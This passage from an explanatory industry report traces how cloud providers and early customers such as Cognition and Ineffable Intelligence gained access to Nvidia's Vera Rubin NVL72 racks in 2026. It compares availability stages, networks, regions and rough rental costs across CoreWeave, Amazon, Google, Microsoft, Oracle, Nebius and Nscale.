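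During those months, CoreWeave promoted the rack as a product but did not offer it for general use. At the June 30 launch event, CoreWeave's Chen Goldberg presented the rack as a machine for AI agents that work continuously (Albertson, 2026, *Computing architecture redefined*). On its product page, CoreWeave gave no availability date for Vera Rubin but invited "select customers interested in large-scale deployments" to ask for a capacity planning meeting.

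*CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported on the autumn announcement from the conference: the rack was now available in CoreWeave's cloud, and Cognition was the first customer. Existing customers would be able to run Vera Rubin with the same tools they used for their GB200 and GB300 racks. Goldberg said CoreWeave's engineering was meant to let customers put each new generation into production within days. If that works and CoreWeave has racks for them, the next customers should wait much less time than Cognition did.

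News reports called the rack "available", but CoreWeave's blog described it as "now in limited availability". The wording was probably deliberate, because on the same page CoreWeave calls other products, including its research agent ARIA, "generally available" and labels another a preview. Nvidia also used the term when CoreWeave launched its GB200 service, crediting it as the first cloud to make the Blackwell platform generally available. Both companies could have described Vera Rubin the same way if the term applied.

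The offer was therefore a form of early access, and a paying customer was already running real work on the machines. It was most likely reserved capacity, which CoreWeave allocated to selected customers after discussing their needs. That would fit the invitation to capacity planning meetings and the decision to start with a whole cluster for one company. "Limited" could mean a handful of customers or several dozen, and it could reflect either a shortage of racks or a service that CoreWeave did not yet consider ready for everyone.

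## When did Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle open Vera Rubin to customers?

Amazon is the only one of the four companies with a confirmed date for general availability, December 1, 2026. One startup was using Google's hardware through early access more than four months before that. Microsoft was offering a preview by November 19. Oracle introduced its Vera Rubin product in March and had racks running in July, but it is unclear when customers could first use them.

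The clouds opened Vera Rubin to customers in a different order from the one in which they got the hardware. Microsoft switched on a rack in March but was still at the preview stage in November. Amazon was not on Nvidia's August list of clouds with running racks, but it declared general availability 12 days after Nvidia described Microsoft's preview. A cloud can use its early racks without a public launch, for tests, for its own models or for customers with reserved clusters.

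All four companies build on the same Nvidia design. Their offers differ mainly in how customers access the machines, where the machines are, and which network connects the racks.

### Google's A5X and the Virgo network

In March 2026, during Nvidia's GTC conference, Google Cloud (2026) listed support for the Vera Rubin NVL72 as "upcoming". The same list labelled virtual machines with a fraction of a GPU as a preview, so "upcoming" evidently meant an earlier stage than preview. In April, at its Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas, Google announced its Vera Rubin product as the A5X bare-metal instances, according to Nvidia.

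By July 21, Google's first A5X instance was running for the startup Ineffable Intelligence. Nvidia did not report where it was or how many GPUs it had. An instance may be only part of a rack; Amazon, for example, assembles its rack-sized machines from several instances. Nvidia's July report therefore does not show how much capacity Google had.

In October, Google planned to make the A5X generally available in Europe in November. That launch is unconfirmed, so early access is the last stage the A5X is known to have reached. If the launch went ahead on time, Google was the first of the four to reach general availability, ahead of Amazon.

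Bare-metal access suits AI developers who want to tune every layer of their system and would use the whole machine anyway. But replacing a broken machine takes more work, as it does at CoreWeave.

Virgo is Google's own scale-out network, equivalent to the InfiniBand or Spectrum-X network that a CoreWeave customer would choose. CoreWeave's Ethernet design uses Nvidia's switches and network cards, while Google connects Nvidia's cards, the ConnectX-9 SuperNICs, to Virgo.

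Data going to a GPU at another site must also cross a long-distance link between the two data centres. Nvidia says A5X clusters can have tens of thousands of Rubin GPUs at one site and nearly a million across several. That implies fewer than 100,000 per site, so a cluster of nearly a million would need at least about ten sites.

| Cluster | Racks | Power, at Nvidia's planning figure of 2.5 kW per GPU |
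|---|---|---|
| 20,000 GPUs | 278 | 50 megawatts |
| 90,000 GPUs | 1,250 | 225 megawatts |
| 1 million GPUs | About 13,900 | 2.5 gigawatts |

The power figure in the last row is more than twice the power supply of CoreWeave's entire business. Google's numbers, like CoreWeave's figure of 120,000 GPUs, are for what the network could connect, so they can't be used to estimate how many racks Google had installed in 2026.

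A million GPUs at ten sites would also be less useful for a single job than a million in one building. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between two sites 500 kilometres apart takes at least 5 milliseconds. In that time, one Rubin GPU could in theory do 175 trillion training operations. A developer who trains a model across sites therefore has to arrange the work so that distant GPUs exchange results less often. Serving a finished model is easier to spread out, since each site can run its own copy for its own users.

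### Amazon's two P7 products

Amazon's plans for Vera Rubin were public a year before the service opened. In December 2025, at Amazon's annual cloud conference, re:Invent, Nvidia wrote that its Vera Rubin design would support two Amazon technologies, the Nitro System and the Elastic Fabric Adapter. At the next re:Invent, on December 1, 2026, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced the finished products and said they were "both available today" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

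The two products are the P7-VeraRubin UltraServer and the P7-Rubin instance. Only the first is a Vera Rubin NVL72. Amazon uses the term "UltraServer" for a group of instances with a dedicated fast connection between their GPUs. In this one, NVLink connects all 72 GPUs. The P7-Rubin instance has eight Rubin GPUs, and its name omits "Vera", which suggests that it uses a different CPU.

Most of the practical details come from AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026), a machine-written summary of Amazon's notice. Where it overlaps with Haranas's account and Buck's post for Nvidia, all three agree on what Amazon launched. The details on regions and how to buy come from AiSeek alone.

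| | P7-VeraRubin UltraServer | P7-Rubin instance |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs | 72, in one NVLink group | 8 |
| GPU memory, at 288 GB per GPU | 20.7 TB | 2.3 TB |
| Model size Amazon and Nvidia have in mind | Several trillion parameters | Up to about 1 trillion parameters |
| Suggested work | Serving very large mixture-of-experts models, reasoning over long texts, fine-tuning large models | Medium to large training jobs, serving reasoning and multimodal models, reinforcement learning after the main training |
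| First region | Northern Virginia | Oregon |
| Way to buy | Capacity Blocks | Capacity Blocks |

#### Whom each product suits

Memory explains much of the split at one trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. A trillion parameters take about 0.5 TB in a four-bit format and 2 TB at 16 bits. If the eight GPUs in a P7-Rubin instance have the usual 288 GB each, a trillion-parameter model fits at either precision, although at 16 bits only 0.3 TB is left for the conversations in progress. A five-trillion-parameter model needs 2.5 TB even at four bits, which is too much for eight GPUs but only about an eighth of an UltraServer's memory.

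Training takes far more space, because the system must also store how each parameter is changing. With a common method that needs about 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 16 TB, not counting the training data and intermediate results. It would fill most of one UltraServer, or require seven P7-Rubin instances. The seven instances would have to exchange much of their data over the slower scale-out network, while the UltraServer could keep it all on NVLink.

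For the largest jobs, Amazon joins many UltraServers into an UltraCluster. Buck recommends UltraClusters for training and serving the biggest frontier models (the most capable of their time). So a single UltraServer is meant for companies that run or adapt a very large model, and an UltraCluster is meant for the few that build one from scratch.

The smaller product lets a customer whose model fits on eight GPUs rent only eight, instead of the 72 in an UltraServer. Buck quotes one customer, Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Datadog plans to use Vera Rubin for its own specialised models, but the post doesn't make clear which of the two products it has chosen.

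#### Buying time on an UltraServer

Capacity Blocks are reservations. AWS's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* explains how they work for an earlier generation. The customer reserves machines for a set period and pays in advance, at a price fixed at the time of purchase. If the same terms apply to the P7, a customer can be sure of having the machines on the agreed dates but has to know those dates beforehand. That works well for a training run with a planned end, but is less convenient for a chatbot that must stay online indefinitely and whose traffic is hard to predict.

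Amazon's Vera Rubin launch was still more open than its GB300 launch, because customers had a published way to reserve machines. Amazon also declared its GB300 racks generally available, on December 2, 2025, but it told interested customers to contact their sales representative, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025). Neither method guarantees that a machine is free, and the launch reports do not include the number of UltraServers available.

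Location was another limit. At launch, each product was in one American region, with UltraServers in Virginia and P7-Rubin instances in Oregon. A customer who wanted to train a model on UltraServers and serve it from P7-Rubin instances would have to copy it between the two. Customers that must keep their data in Europe or Asia could not use either region. For them, AiSeek lists "AI Factories", which Amazon offers to customers with digital-sovereignty requirements, meaning rules about which country controls their data and computers. AiSeek gives no dates or sites for Vera Rubin deliveries through AI Factories.

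#### The network between UltraServers

Amazon has replaced more of Nvidia's networking than Google has. Its UltraServers connect to one another through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a proprietary network technology that runs on Amazon's Nitro cards. According to AiSeek, each UltraServer in an UltraCluster has a network bandwidth of up to 115.2 terabits a second. That is 1.6 terabits a second for each of its 72 GPUs.

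Garman's keynote supports this total. He said the new seventh-generation Nitro card carries up to 1.6 terabits a second, four times as much as the sixth, and 72 of these cards, one for each GPU, would provide the total. The fourfold increase also fits AWS's older figures. *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) lists a maximum of 28.8 terabits a second for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 0.4 terabits a second per GPU.

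CoreWeave gives the same figure for its Vera Rubin racks, 1.6 terabits per second per GPU. At that speed, a GPU could send all 288 GB of its memory to another rack in about 1.4 seconds. At the 0.4 terabits per second of Amazon's GB200 racks, the transfer would take almost 6 seconds. Sending the same data over NVLink to a GPU in the same rack would take about 0.2 seconds.

The two networks have equal speeds but may perform differently when busy. CoreWeave describes its network as non-blocking. Amazon's 115.2 terabits is the maximum for one UltraServer, and each UltraServer in a large cluster could get less if the switches behind it were oversubscribed. Garman said that EFA gives customers "highly consistent network performance" and better stability than other clouds whose customers share a network, but the keynote coverage includes no measurements to compare with CoreWeave's design.

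He also reported that the new card handles 50% more packets a second and ten times as many messages. These rates matter because a mixture-of-experts model sends many small pieces of data, so a card can reach its message limit long before it uses all the cable's bandwidth.

Amazon also cites security and convenience. According to AiSeek, Amazon says that Nitro prevents anyone, including Amazon, from accessing a customer's work, encrypts traffic on the EFA network by default, and can install updates while the machines keep running. Garman added that customers like to have their GPUs in the same place as the data and programs they already keep with Amazon. Those customers might not find it worth moving to another cloud, even to get a new Nvidia rack two months earlier.

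### Microsoft's preview

In January 2026, Microsoft (2026) wrote that it would install Vera Rubin NVL72 racks in its largest new AI data centres, including the existing Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. It claimed to have anticipated the power, cooling and network needs of Nvidia's new systems years in advance.

Microsoft's customer offer became visible in November at Ignite, its conference for business customers. On November 19, Salvator (2026) wrote for Nvidia in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* that the two companies were "expanding access" to Azure virtual machines on Vera Rubin NVL72 systems. Some access must have existed before it could expand, so the first customers, or at least outside testers, probably had it before the conference.

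Further down, Salvator refers to "Azure's Vera Rubin preview". Microsoft decides what to call its own service, but Nvidia's description is probably accurate. Nvidia announced Amazon's general availability in a headline less than two weeks later, and it would have had a strong incentive to do the same for Microsoft if Azure had reached that stage.

It is less clear what sort of preview this was. Salvator gives no sign-up route for Vera Rubin and no date for the next step, whereas the same post has both a limited preview open for sign-ups and a public one due in early 2027 for an unrelated feature of Microsoft's cloud-hosted Windows PCs. Microsoft may have been choosing the Vera Rubin participants itself, in which case the preview differed little from early access.

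According to Salvator's post, Azure's racks were running "in Azure data centers" by November, though they might still have been in a laboratory in July. Salvator did not name a site or a region, but Wisconsin and Atlanta are the most likely locations, given Microsoft's January plan.

#### Virtual machines and confidential computing

Microsoft offers virtual machines, which put a layer of software between the customer and the rack that Google's bare-metal customers don't have. Microsoft's customers therefore rely on Microsoft's software to keep outsiders and its own staff away from a model that may have been very expensive to train.

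Confidential computing is meant to reduce that dependence. The processor keeps data encrypted except inside protected areas of the hardware, and a procedure called attestation lets the customer check the machine before trusting it. In outline, it works like this:

1. The hardware produces a signed report on its own identity and on the software it has loaded.
2. The customer compares the report with the values expected from an untampered machine.
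3. If they match, the customer releases the key that unlocks the model or data.
4. The model runs inside the protected hardware, where the cloud's administrators cannot read it.

The check is harder for an NVL72 than for a single server because a model spread over 72 GPUs is only as safe as the least protected part of the rack. Nvidia has promoted the rack's ability to protect all its parts together, but Salvator wrote in November that Microsoft and Nvidia were still working together to extend confidential computing to bare-metal and rack-scale systems. The rack may have had the hardware for this before Azure had a finished service that used it. A bank or hospital that wanted Vera Rubin for this feature would have had reason to ask Microsoft what the preview covered.

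#### Scale and network

Salvator cites a result from MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, to show that Azure can run large systems. Azure trained a model on 10,240 GPUs at once, the largest entry in that round. This is good evidence that Microsoft can operate a big cluster, but the test used GB200 racks, so it doesn't show how many Vera Rubin racks were in the preview or how well they performed.

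It is also unclear what network the preview uses. In July, Nvidia named Microsoft, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and Tesla among the first companies to adopt its Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches. CoreWeave's 102.4-terabit switches use Spectrum-6 chips, so Azure's racks could have a similar network. However, Nvidia did not say which racks Microsoft's switches connect, so Microsoft could be using them elsewhere.

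Some of Microsoft's racks will not depend on the preview of Azure's virtual machines. Nvidia wrote in July that Mistral's computing service and Microsoft's AI infrastructure in Europe would together use tens of thousands of GPUs, and Mistral could start work on its share during the preview.

### Oracle's Supercluster

In March 2026, Oracle introduced a "next-generation OCI Supercluster" based on Vera Rubin. OCI is Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the company's cloud, and Supercluster is its name for a large group of GPUs on a fast shared network. About three months later, Oracle showed pictures of a rack that it was testing, so in March it could only have been announcing a plan.

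Oracle's network, Acceleron, uses RoCE and several parallel planes, like CoreWeave's Ethernet design. It also has "converged" network cards, which handle networking work that the main processors would otherwise do.

The planes allow larger clusters and can also make them more robust. If a GPU has one link to each of four planes and a switch in one plane fails, the GPU can keep working with three quarters of its bandwidth, whereas a GPU with only one link would be cut off.

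Oracle promises "nearly limitless" scale but gives no number that customers could compare with Google's tens of thousands of GPUs per site or CoreWeave's 120,000.

In July, Nvidia also named OCI, along with CoreWeave and Lambda, as one of the first adopters of its switches with co-packaged optics. An ordinary switch sends electrical signals to plug-in modules at its edge, which turn them into light for the fibre cables. Co-packaged optics move that conversion next to the switch chip. Nvidia says this uses a fifth of the power and makes interruptions ten times rarer. Both gains would matter in a cluster with many thousands of optical links, where even a small failure rate means frequent repairs. Nvidia did not say that Oracle would use these switches for its Vera Rubin racks.

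For Oracle, the last firmly dated events are the June tests and Nvidia's statements in July and August that racks were running. It is unclear what happened next, including whether Oracle opened the Supercluster to customers at its autumn conference.

### Prices and the state of the four offers

Rental prices are the biggest gap in what is known about the four services. Nvidia advertises the A5X as having up to ten times lower cost per token for inference (running a finished model) than the previous generation, but customers can't use that efficiency claim to estimate their spending without knowing the rental price.

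The cost of a token is the hourly price of the machine divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If a new rack produces ten times as many tokens as an old one, each token costs a tenth as much at the same rent, or a fifth as much at twice the rent. The cloud provider sets the rent, so it decides how much of the saving reaches the customer. While Vera Rubin racks are scarce, providers have little reason to pass all of it on.

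In the first days of December 2026, a new customer therefore had only one confirmed public way to get access to a Vera Rubin NVL72 from a hyperscaler, which was a Capacity Block in Northern Virginia. The table shows what is known about all four companies. "Not established" means that the evidence doesn't settle the point, though the company may well have published the answer.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | Oracle |
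|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A5X bare-metal instances | P7-VeraRubin UltraServers | Azure virtual machines | OCI Supercluster |
| First announced | Support "upcoming" in March 2026; A5X named in April | Plans in December 2025; P7 launched on December 1, 2026 | Plans in January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Early access | By July 21, for one startup | Not established | Probably before November 19 | Not established |
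| Preview | Not established | Not established | By November 19, according to Salvator | Not established |
| General availability | Planned for Europe in November; unconfirmed | December 1, 2026 | Still in preview on November 19 | Not established |
| Regions | Europe planned | Northern Virginia | Not established; Wisconsin and Atlanta planned for racks | Not established |
| Scale-out network | Virgo, with Nvidia's ConnectX-9 cards | EFA, with Amazon's Nitro cards; up to 1.6 Tb/s per GPU | Not established | Acceleron |
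| Way to buy | Not established | Capacity Blocks or AI Factories | Not established | Not established |
| Price | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

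## Which smaller AI clouds installed Vera Rubin in 2026?

Besides CoreWeave, at least two specialist AI clouds had switched on Vera Rubin NVL72 racks by early December 2026. Nebius had a rack running by late August, according to Nvidia, and Nscale started its first racks in November. It is unclear whether either company had let customers use its racks. Mistral, the French AI developer, was to add thousands of Rubin GPUs under an agreement with Microsoft, but Nvidia gave no delivery date when it described the deal in July.

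Specialist clouds also supply the hyperscalers they compete with. Nebius has long-term contracts with Microsoft and Meta, and Nscale is preparing at least 30,000 Rubin GPUs for Microsoft. A specialist may therefore install racks for a much larger company and never list them in its own catalogue.

### Nebius after the first rack

Nebius is based in Amsterdam and separated from the Russian internet company Yandex in 2024. Nvidia described the rack in Finland as "the first of many systems" that Nebius would install around the world. The phrase "global availability" in the heading of the same post meant that Nebius would bring the racks to both Europe and the United States, not that the service was open to everyone.

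Nebius chose to connect its racks with Nvidia's Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches, the same generation that CoreWeave uses. In a separate post about the switches, Nvidia listed Nebius among the first companies that would install them.

At full speed, a rack's GPUs send 115.2 terabits a second, more than one of these 102.4-terabit switches can carry. For a non-blocking network with 32 GPUs to each leaf switch, Nebius would need nine leaf switches for every four racks, and about half as many spine switches. It could use fewer if it accepted some oversubscription. Nebius evidently ordered this equipment for a cluster.

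Nvidia's July post does not name a site in the United States. The obvious candidate is Nebius's 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey, its largest site, which was under construction in March, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At Nvidia's planning figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the campus could power 120,000 Rubin GPUs, though Nebius may well fill much of it with older chips.

That project has run into delays. In August, an investor asked about a local hearing that had ended without a vote on the site plan, which the developer had revised to power the campus with fuel cells. Nebius's infrastructure chief, Andrey Korolenko, replied that the change should not have much effect on the schedule, according to Zhitong Finance's machine-translated transcript, *Nebius (NBIS.US) Q2 Conference Call*.

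Three months later, Nebius reported that some capacity in data centres owned by other companies, including later phases in New Jersey, had slipped to the first half of 2027. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) added that the related customer contracts remained in force. Tech.eu also covered the delays in *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026). ServerNews does not link the delays to Vera Rubin, so they may have affected older hardware instead.

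### Could customers rent Vera Rubin from Nebius?

In January, Nebius had promised to offer Vera Rubin through two services. Its AI Cloud rents out computing power, so customers would know which GPUs they were getting. Token Factory runs finished models for customers, who could use a Vera Rubin rack without renting one, and perhaps without knowing it.

In August, Nebius sales head Marc Boroditsky said the company was still discussing Vera Rubin with all four customers that had recently signed contracts averaging more than $1 billion. They included the AI developers Reflection and Cohere. One of the four had wanted a large cluster of GB300 racks.

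New customers would have had trouble getting access even if Nebius had opened the service by December. The company told investors in August that it had again sold all its available capacity. It also said it could sell all the capacity planned for 2027 on current terms, but was holding some back because it expected prices to rise closer to delivery.

Customers who could pay in advance had an advantage. On the large contracts Nebius signed in the second quarter of 2026, advance payments covered 50% to 60% of the investment needed to fulfil them. In the third quarter, according to ServerNews, they covered more than 100% on contracts that met certain criteria, so those customers were in effect paying for the machines before Nebius installed them.

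Nebius's prices also allow a rough estimate of what a Vera Rubin rack might cost to rent, which is unknown for all four hyperscalers. In August, its one- to three-year contracts brought in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt, presumably per year, like the figure ServerNews reported for the third quarter. If Vera Rubin rented at the same rate, a 180-kilowatt rack would cost $3.6 million to $4.5 million a year, or about $5.70 to $7.10 per GPU per hour.

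Shorter contracts cost much more. Nebius said it was negotiating deals of up to six months at $40 million to $50 million per megawatt, which would double the estimate to between $11.40 and $14.30 per GPU per hour. Vera Rubin could cost even more, because those contracts were at least partly for older chips, and customers should be willing to pay more for a megawatt of Vera Rubin if it produces more tokens.

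### Nscale's first racks and its plans for 2027

Nscale, a British company, switched on its first Vera Rubin NVL72 racks in November, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*. The racks use Dell's PowerEdge XE9812, the same model that CoreWeave received in the spring. Nscale did not name the site. It expected to install more racks in the following months. The article does not show that Nscale had finished testing the system or that anyone could rent it.

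Nscale started up its racks in November, ahead of its own schedule. In March, Nscale (2026) had announced that it would bring Vera Rubin to customers in 2027, with more than 100,000 GPUs in Europe. In January, however, Nvidia had listed Nscale among the clouds that would deploy Vera Rubin in 2026. With the November racks, Nscale met Nvidia's date and left most of the work for 2027.

Nscale also said in March that it would be the first provider outside Microsoft to deploy the platform. By November, CoreWeave had a paying customer on its racks and a startup had been using Google's for months. Nebius had a rack running in Finland, so the claim is wrong even for Europe alone, unless Nscale meant a very large deployment.

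Converge Digest reported that Nscale would add more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs for Microsoft in 2027 at its campus in Narvik, Norway. That is about 420 racks, which would need 75 of the site's 230 megawatts by Nvidia's planning figure. With the 100,000 GPUs announced in March, Nscale's plans total about 1,800 racks. A Wccftech headline described these 130,000 GPUs as already "deployed", but the article describes a future deployment.

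Nscale's operating fleet was much smaller, though it was growing fast. The November prospectus for its planned stock market listing listed 50,000 active GPUs of all types, up from 25,000 in the previous version, dated August 31, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). Nscale planned to reach 461,000. Since it had only just started its first Vera Rubin racks, nearly all the active GPUs must have been older models. Ten racks, for example, would have made up less than 2% of the 50,000.

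Much of Nscale's Vera Rubin plan depends on Microsoft. In October, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Microsoft had cancelled a data-centre project in the UK. The plan includes British sites, but it is unclear whether the cancelled project was one of them. The Narvik order is for Norway, so the cancellation need not affect it.

### Mistral's agreement with Microsoft

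Mistral, best known for its AI models, also sells computing power through Mistral Compute. In the introduction to its July posts, Nvidia named Mistral among the partners "deploying" Vera Rubin but did not list it among the clouds with running racks. Going by Nvidia's account, Mistral was still at the planning stage.

Nvidia described Mistral's share of the GPUs only as "thousands". A share of 5,000 would fill about 70 racks and need 12.5 megawatts.

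Nvidia says Mistral will offer its share of the GPUs to customers as a shared platform for training, running and deploying models at scale. It is less clear who will own the machines and whose building will house them. Nvidia wrote that Mistral was "adding its GPU capacity", which suggests that Mistral will control the GPUs, but Mistral could be leasing them.

Nvidia did not say who would pay whom under the agreement. If Microsoft is paying for capacity that Mistral builds, Mistral is acting as a specialist cloud and Microsoft is its customer, as it is Nscale's. If Mistral is paying Microsoft, the GPUs could be in Azure data centres and Mistral would be reselling access to them. Mistral Compute makes the first arrangement plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

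Ownership and location matter more here than in most cloud contracts, because Nvidia presented the deal as a way for Europe to use AI under its own laws and named governments, healthcare and financial services as likely users. A ministry worried about foreign access to its data would want to know whether an American company ran the data center.

The partners offer Mistral's models in Microsoft's public cloud, on private systems connected to that cloud, and on private systems with no outside connection. An organisation using a disconnected system would need its own hardware, so the new Vera Rubin GPUs would presumably serve the other customers, who can send their data to a shared data centre.

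### Where the specialists stood in early December

Lambda, the other specialist cloud on Nvidia's January list, planned to deploy Vera Rubin in 2026, but it is unclear whether the company had installed a rack. The list below is probably incomplete, since Nvidia wrote in July that "many" partners were deploying the system. Other specialist clouds, including some in Asia and the Gulf, may also have installed racks.

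| Company | Last confirmed stage | Date in 2026 | Planned capacity | Open to customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | At least bring-up, in Finland | By August 26 | "Many" systems in Europe and the United States | Promised for the second half of 2026; unconfirmed |
| Nscale | Bring-up, at an unnamed site | By November 19 | About 130,000 Rubin GPUs, mostly for 2027 | Planned for 2027 |
| Mistral | Agreement with Microsoft | July 21 | Thousands of Rubin GPUs | No date given |
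| Lambda | Plan | January 5 | Not established | Not established |

### Why Nvidia supplies smaller clouds early

Nvidia's main stated reason for giving smaller clouds early access is testing, which is how it explained Nebius's access. It also called its cooperation with partners like CoreWeave "mission-critical" to introducing a new generation. The testing explanation is plausible because each cloud connects the rack to its own cooling, network and management software, and some faults may appear in only one setup. But Microsoft had been testing a rack since March, so by July Nebius was probably learning more about its own systems than about basic faults in the rack.

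Geography is another stated reason. Nvidia presented Nebius as a way to reach AI companies in Europe and the United States, and it stressed local control in the Mistral deal. Nvidia's Ian Buck, quoted by Wccftech, made a more general case for Nscale's racks, arguing that AI agents and robots need a new class of supercomputer that can run demanding models efficiently. That argument applies to buying Vera Rubin from any cloud, so it doesn't explain why Nvidia would favour a small one.

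Nvidia also has commercial reasons that it does not mention in these posts. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and connect Nvidia's racks with their own networks. Nebius buys Nvidia's switches as well as its racks, so Nvidia can earn more from each GPU it sells to Nebius. Having more independent clouds as customers also makes Nvidia less dependent on a few very large buyers.

Nvidia has invested in several of these customers. In September, Nscale announced that it had raised $3.36 billion, of which Nvidia was to contribute $1 billion in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Неооблако Nscale привлекло $3,36 млрд в преддверии IPO* (2026). Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave and Nebius.

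Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia gives a cloud company money, the company spends it on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia records the purchase as revenue. This can make demand look stronger than it would be if every buyer had to raise the money elsewhere.

How serious this is depends on how much of the hardware Nvidia's money pays for. Nebius's results allow a rough estimate. The company put the payback time of comparable contracts at 19 months, and its new contracts brought in a little over $25 million per megawatt a year. Together, these figures imply a cost of about $40 million per megawatt. At that cost, $1 billion would pay for 25 megawatts, or about 10,000 Rubin GPUs. That is less than a tenth of what Nscale plans to install, so most of the money must come from other investors, lenders and customers.

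The estimate weakens the claim that Nvidia is paying for its own sales but doesn't disprove it. Nvidia's backing may persuade others to invest or lend, and a customer's advance payment is weaker evidence of independent demand if Nvidia has funded that customer too.

Owning part of a cloud could also tempt Nvidia to favour it when racks are scarce. The order of the first deliveries gives only limited support for this. CoreWeave and Nebius got racks early, but Microsoft had one before either of them announced theirs, and Google's had been in use for months while Nscale was still waiting to switch on its first.

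The greater danger for Nvidia may be that its investment in Nscale depends on the same demand as its sales. If a customer as large as Microsoft cut its orders from Nscale, Nvidia could sell fewer racks and also lose money on its Nscale shares.

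## Which customers and AI labs used the racks first?

Ineffable Intelligence and Cognition are the only customers confirmed to have run their own work on Vera Rubin NVL72 racks in a cloud by early December 2026. Ineffable, a London startup, was testing its training system on Google's A5X by July 21. Cognition, the American company that makes the coding agent Devin, started up a cluster at CoreWeave in early September. OpenAI's workloads ran on a rack in Nvidia's laboratory in July, but not in a cloud. Other companies had signed agreements or announced plans. It is unconfirmed whether anyone had trained a released AI model on the racks or served one from them to the public.

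### Why reinforcement learning suits the rack

Both of the early cloud customers use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. For a coding agent, one round looks roughly like this:

1. The current model attempts thousands of programming tasks, each in a "sandbox", an isolated environment where it can run code without damaging anything else.
2. A program grades each attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
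3. The training software uses the grades to adjust the model's parameters.
4. The GPUs that make the attempts load the new version, and the next round begins.

Generating the attempts is inference, which depends heavily on memory speed. Sandboxes and tests run mostly on CPUs, and adjusting the parameters is ordinary training. A Vera Rubin rack has hardware for all of this, including 36 CPUs linked directly to the GPUs.

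Loading the new version can also take a long time. Sending a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits (2 TB) over a 100-gigabit connection takes 160 seconds, during which the GPUs either sit idle or keep running the outdated model. The same transfer would in theory take less than 0.2 seconds at the full speed of a rack's connection to the scale-out network, 115.2 terabits a second.

### Ineffable Intelligence at Google

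According to Nvidia, Ineffable is developing "superlearners", systems that learn from their own experience in simulated environments instead of from a fixed collection of data. The company does not build large language models. Many simulations run at once, and the software uses their results to improve the policy, the part of the system that chooses what to do. It then evaluates the improved policy.

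This kind of work is especially sensitive to delays because an agent's next action depends on the result of its last one, so the steps within a simulation have to happen in order. A million one-millisecond steps take about 17 minutes, and adding a millisecond of delay to each step would double that. Running more simulations in parallel produces more experience but doesn't make any of them faster. On a Vera Rubin rack, a developer could run the simulators on the Vera CPUs, close to the GPUs that compute the agent's actions. Nvidia did not report whether Ineffable does this.

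Lasse Espeholt, the startup's cofounder, said the team was "up and running almost immediately" and was "already testing infra for our superlearners". Teams run such tests before committing to a long training run, to check that the simulators, training software and network work together and keep up with one another.

The claim comes from a promotional post, but it is more credible than most of the "firsts" in this rollout because it is modest and specific, and a named user of the machine supports it. It is unclear how many GPUs Ineffable had, or whether it trained a complete system on them later in the year.

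### Cognition at CoreWeave

Cognition is a much larger business. Riley (2026), in *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation*, put its revenue at nearly $900 million. The article appeared on September 8, around the time the company started using its Vera Rubin cluster. Its main product, Devin, plans, writes and reviews code, and helps fix problems in software already in use.

Patrizio reported that the cluster was used for inference with Cognition's SWE-2 model and for reinforcement learning. CoreWeave described the inference test as the first that a customer had run itself on the new platform. Cognition measured higher throughput on the cluster than on GB200 racks for both kinds of work.

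A coding agent needs a lot of memory because one task can involve many calls to the model, and each call adds to a record of code, commands and error messages. The GPUs have to keep a processed form of that record in memory or compute it again, possibly for thousands of tasks at once. The rack's 20.7 TB of fast GPU memory can hold many such records alongside the model.

Cognition also trains continuously. Silas Alberti, its head of research, said in an interview at CoreWeave's conference, "Our runs are always on" (Gayton, 2026, *Cognition Scales AI Agent Infrastructure*). Cognition still packages its work into releases, but it keeps looking for new data and reward signals between them. It trains in data centres across several countries on more than one continent, so the CoreWeave cluster is probably only part of the hardware it uses.

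With that way of working, Alberti said, if a single replica goes down, the whole training run goes down with it. A replica is one copy of the model, running on its own group of GPUs. Alberti's target is 99.99% reliability. Reliability has to be that high because the chance that at least one replica is down grows with the number of replicas. If each works 99.99% of the time and they fail independently, 100 replicas are all working 99% of the time, but 1,000 replicas only about 90% of the time.

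A new type of rack is a risk for a customer with such a target. Alberti gave research as the reason for wanting early access, since Cognition's staff could study the system and adapt their models to it. For example, a developer that knows the rack's memory and link speeds can choose a model size that fits inside one NVLink group.

The evidence for Cognition's use is better than for Ineffable's because it includes a start date, two workloads and measured results. But both companies had an interest in good publicity. The size of the cluster is unclear, as is whether the racks handled requests from Devin's paying users. CoreWeave's Chen Goldberg said only that the gains could allow more Devin sessions per GPU, and a company can run an inference benchmark without connecting the machine to its product.

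### OpenAI's workloads in Nvidia's laboratory

On July 21, Tom's Hardware reported that a Vera Rubin NVL72 was running OpenAI workloads in a previously undisclosed Nvidia laboratory near the company's headquarters (Roach, 2026, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*).

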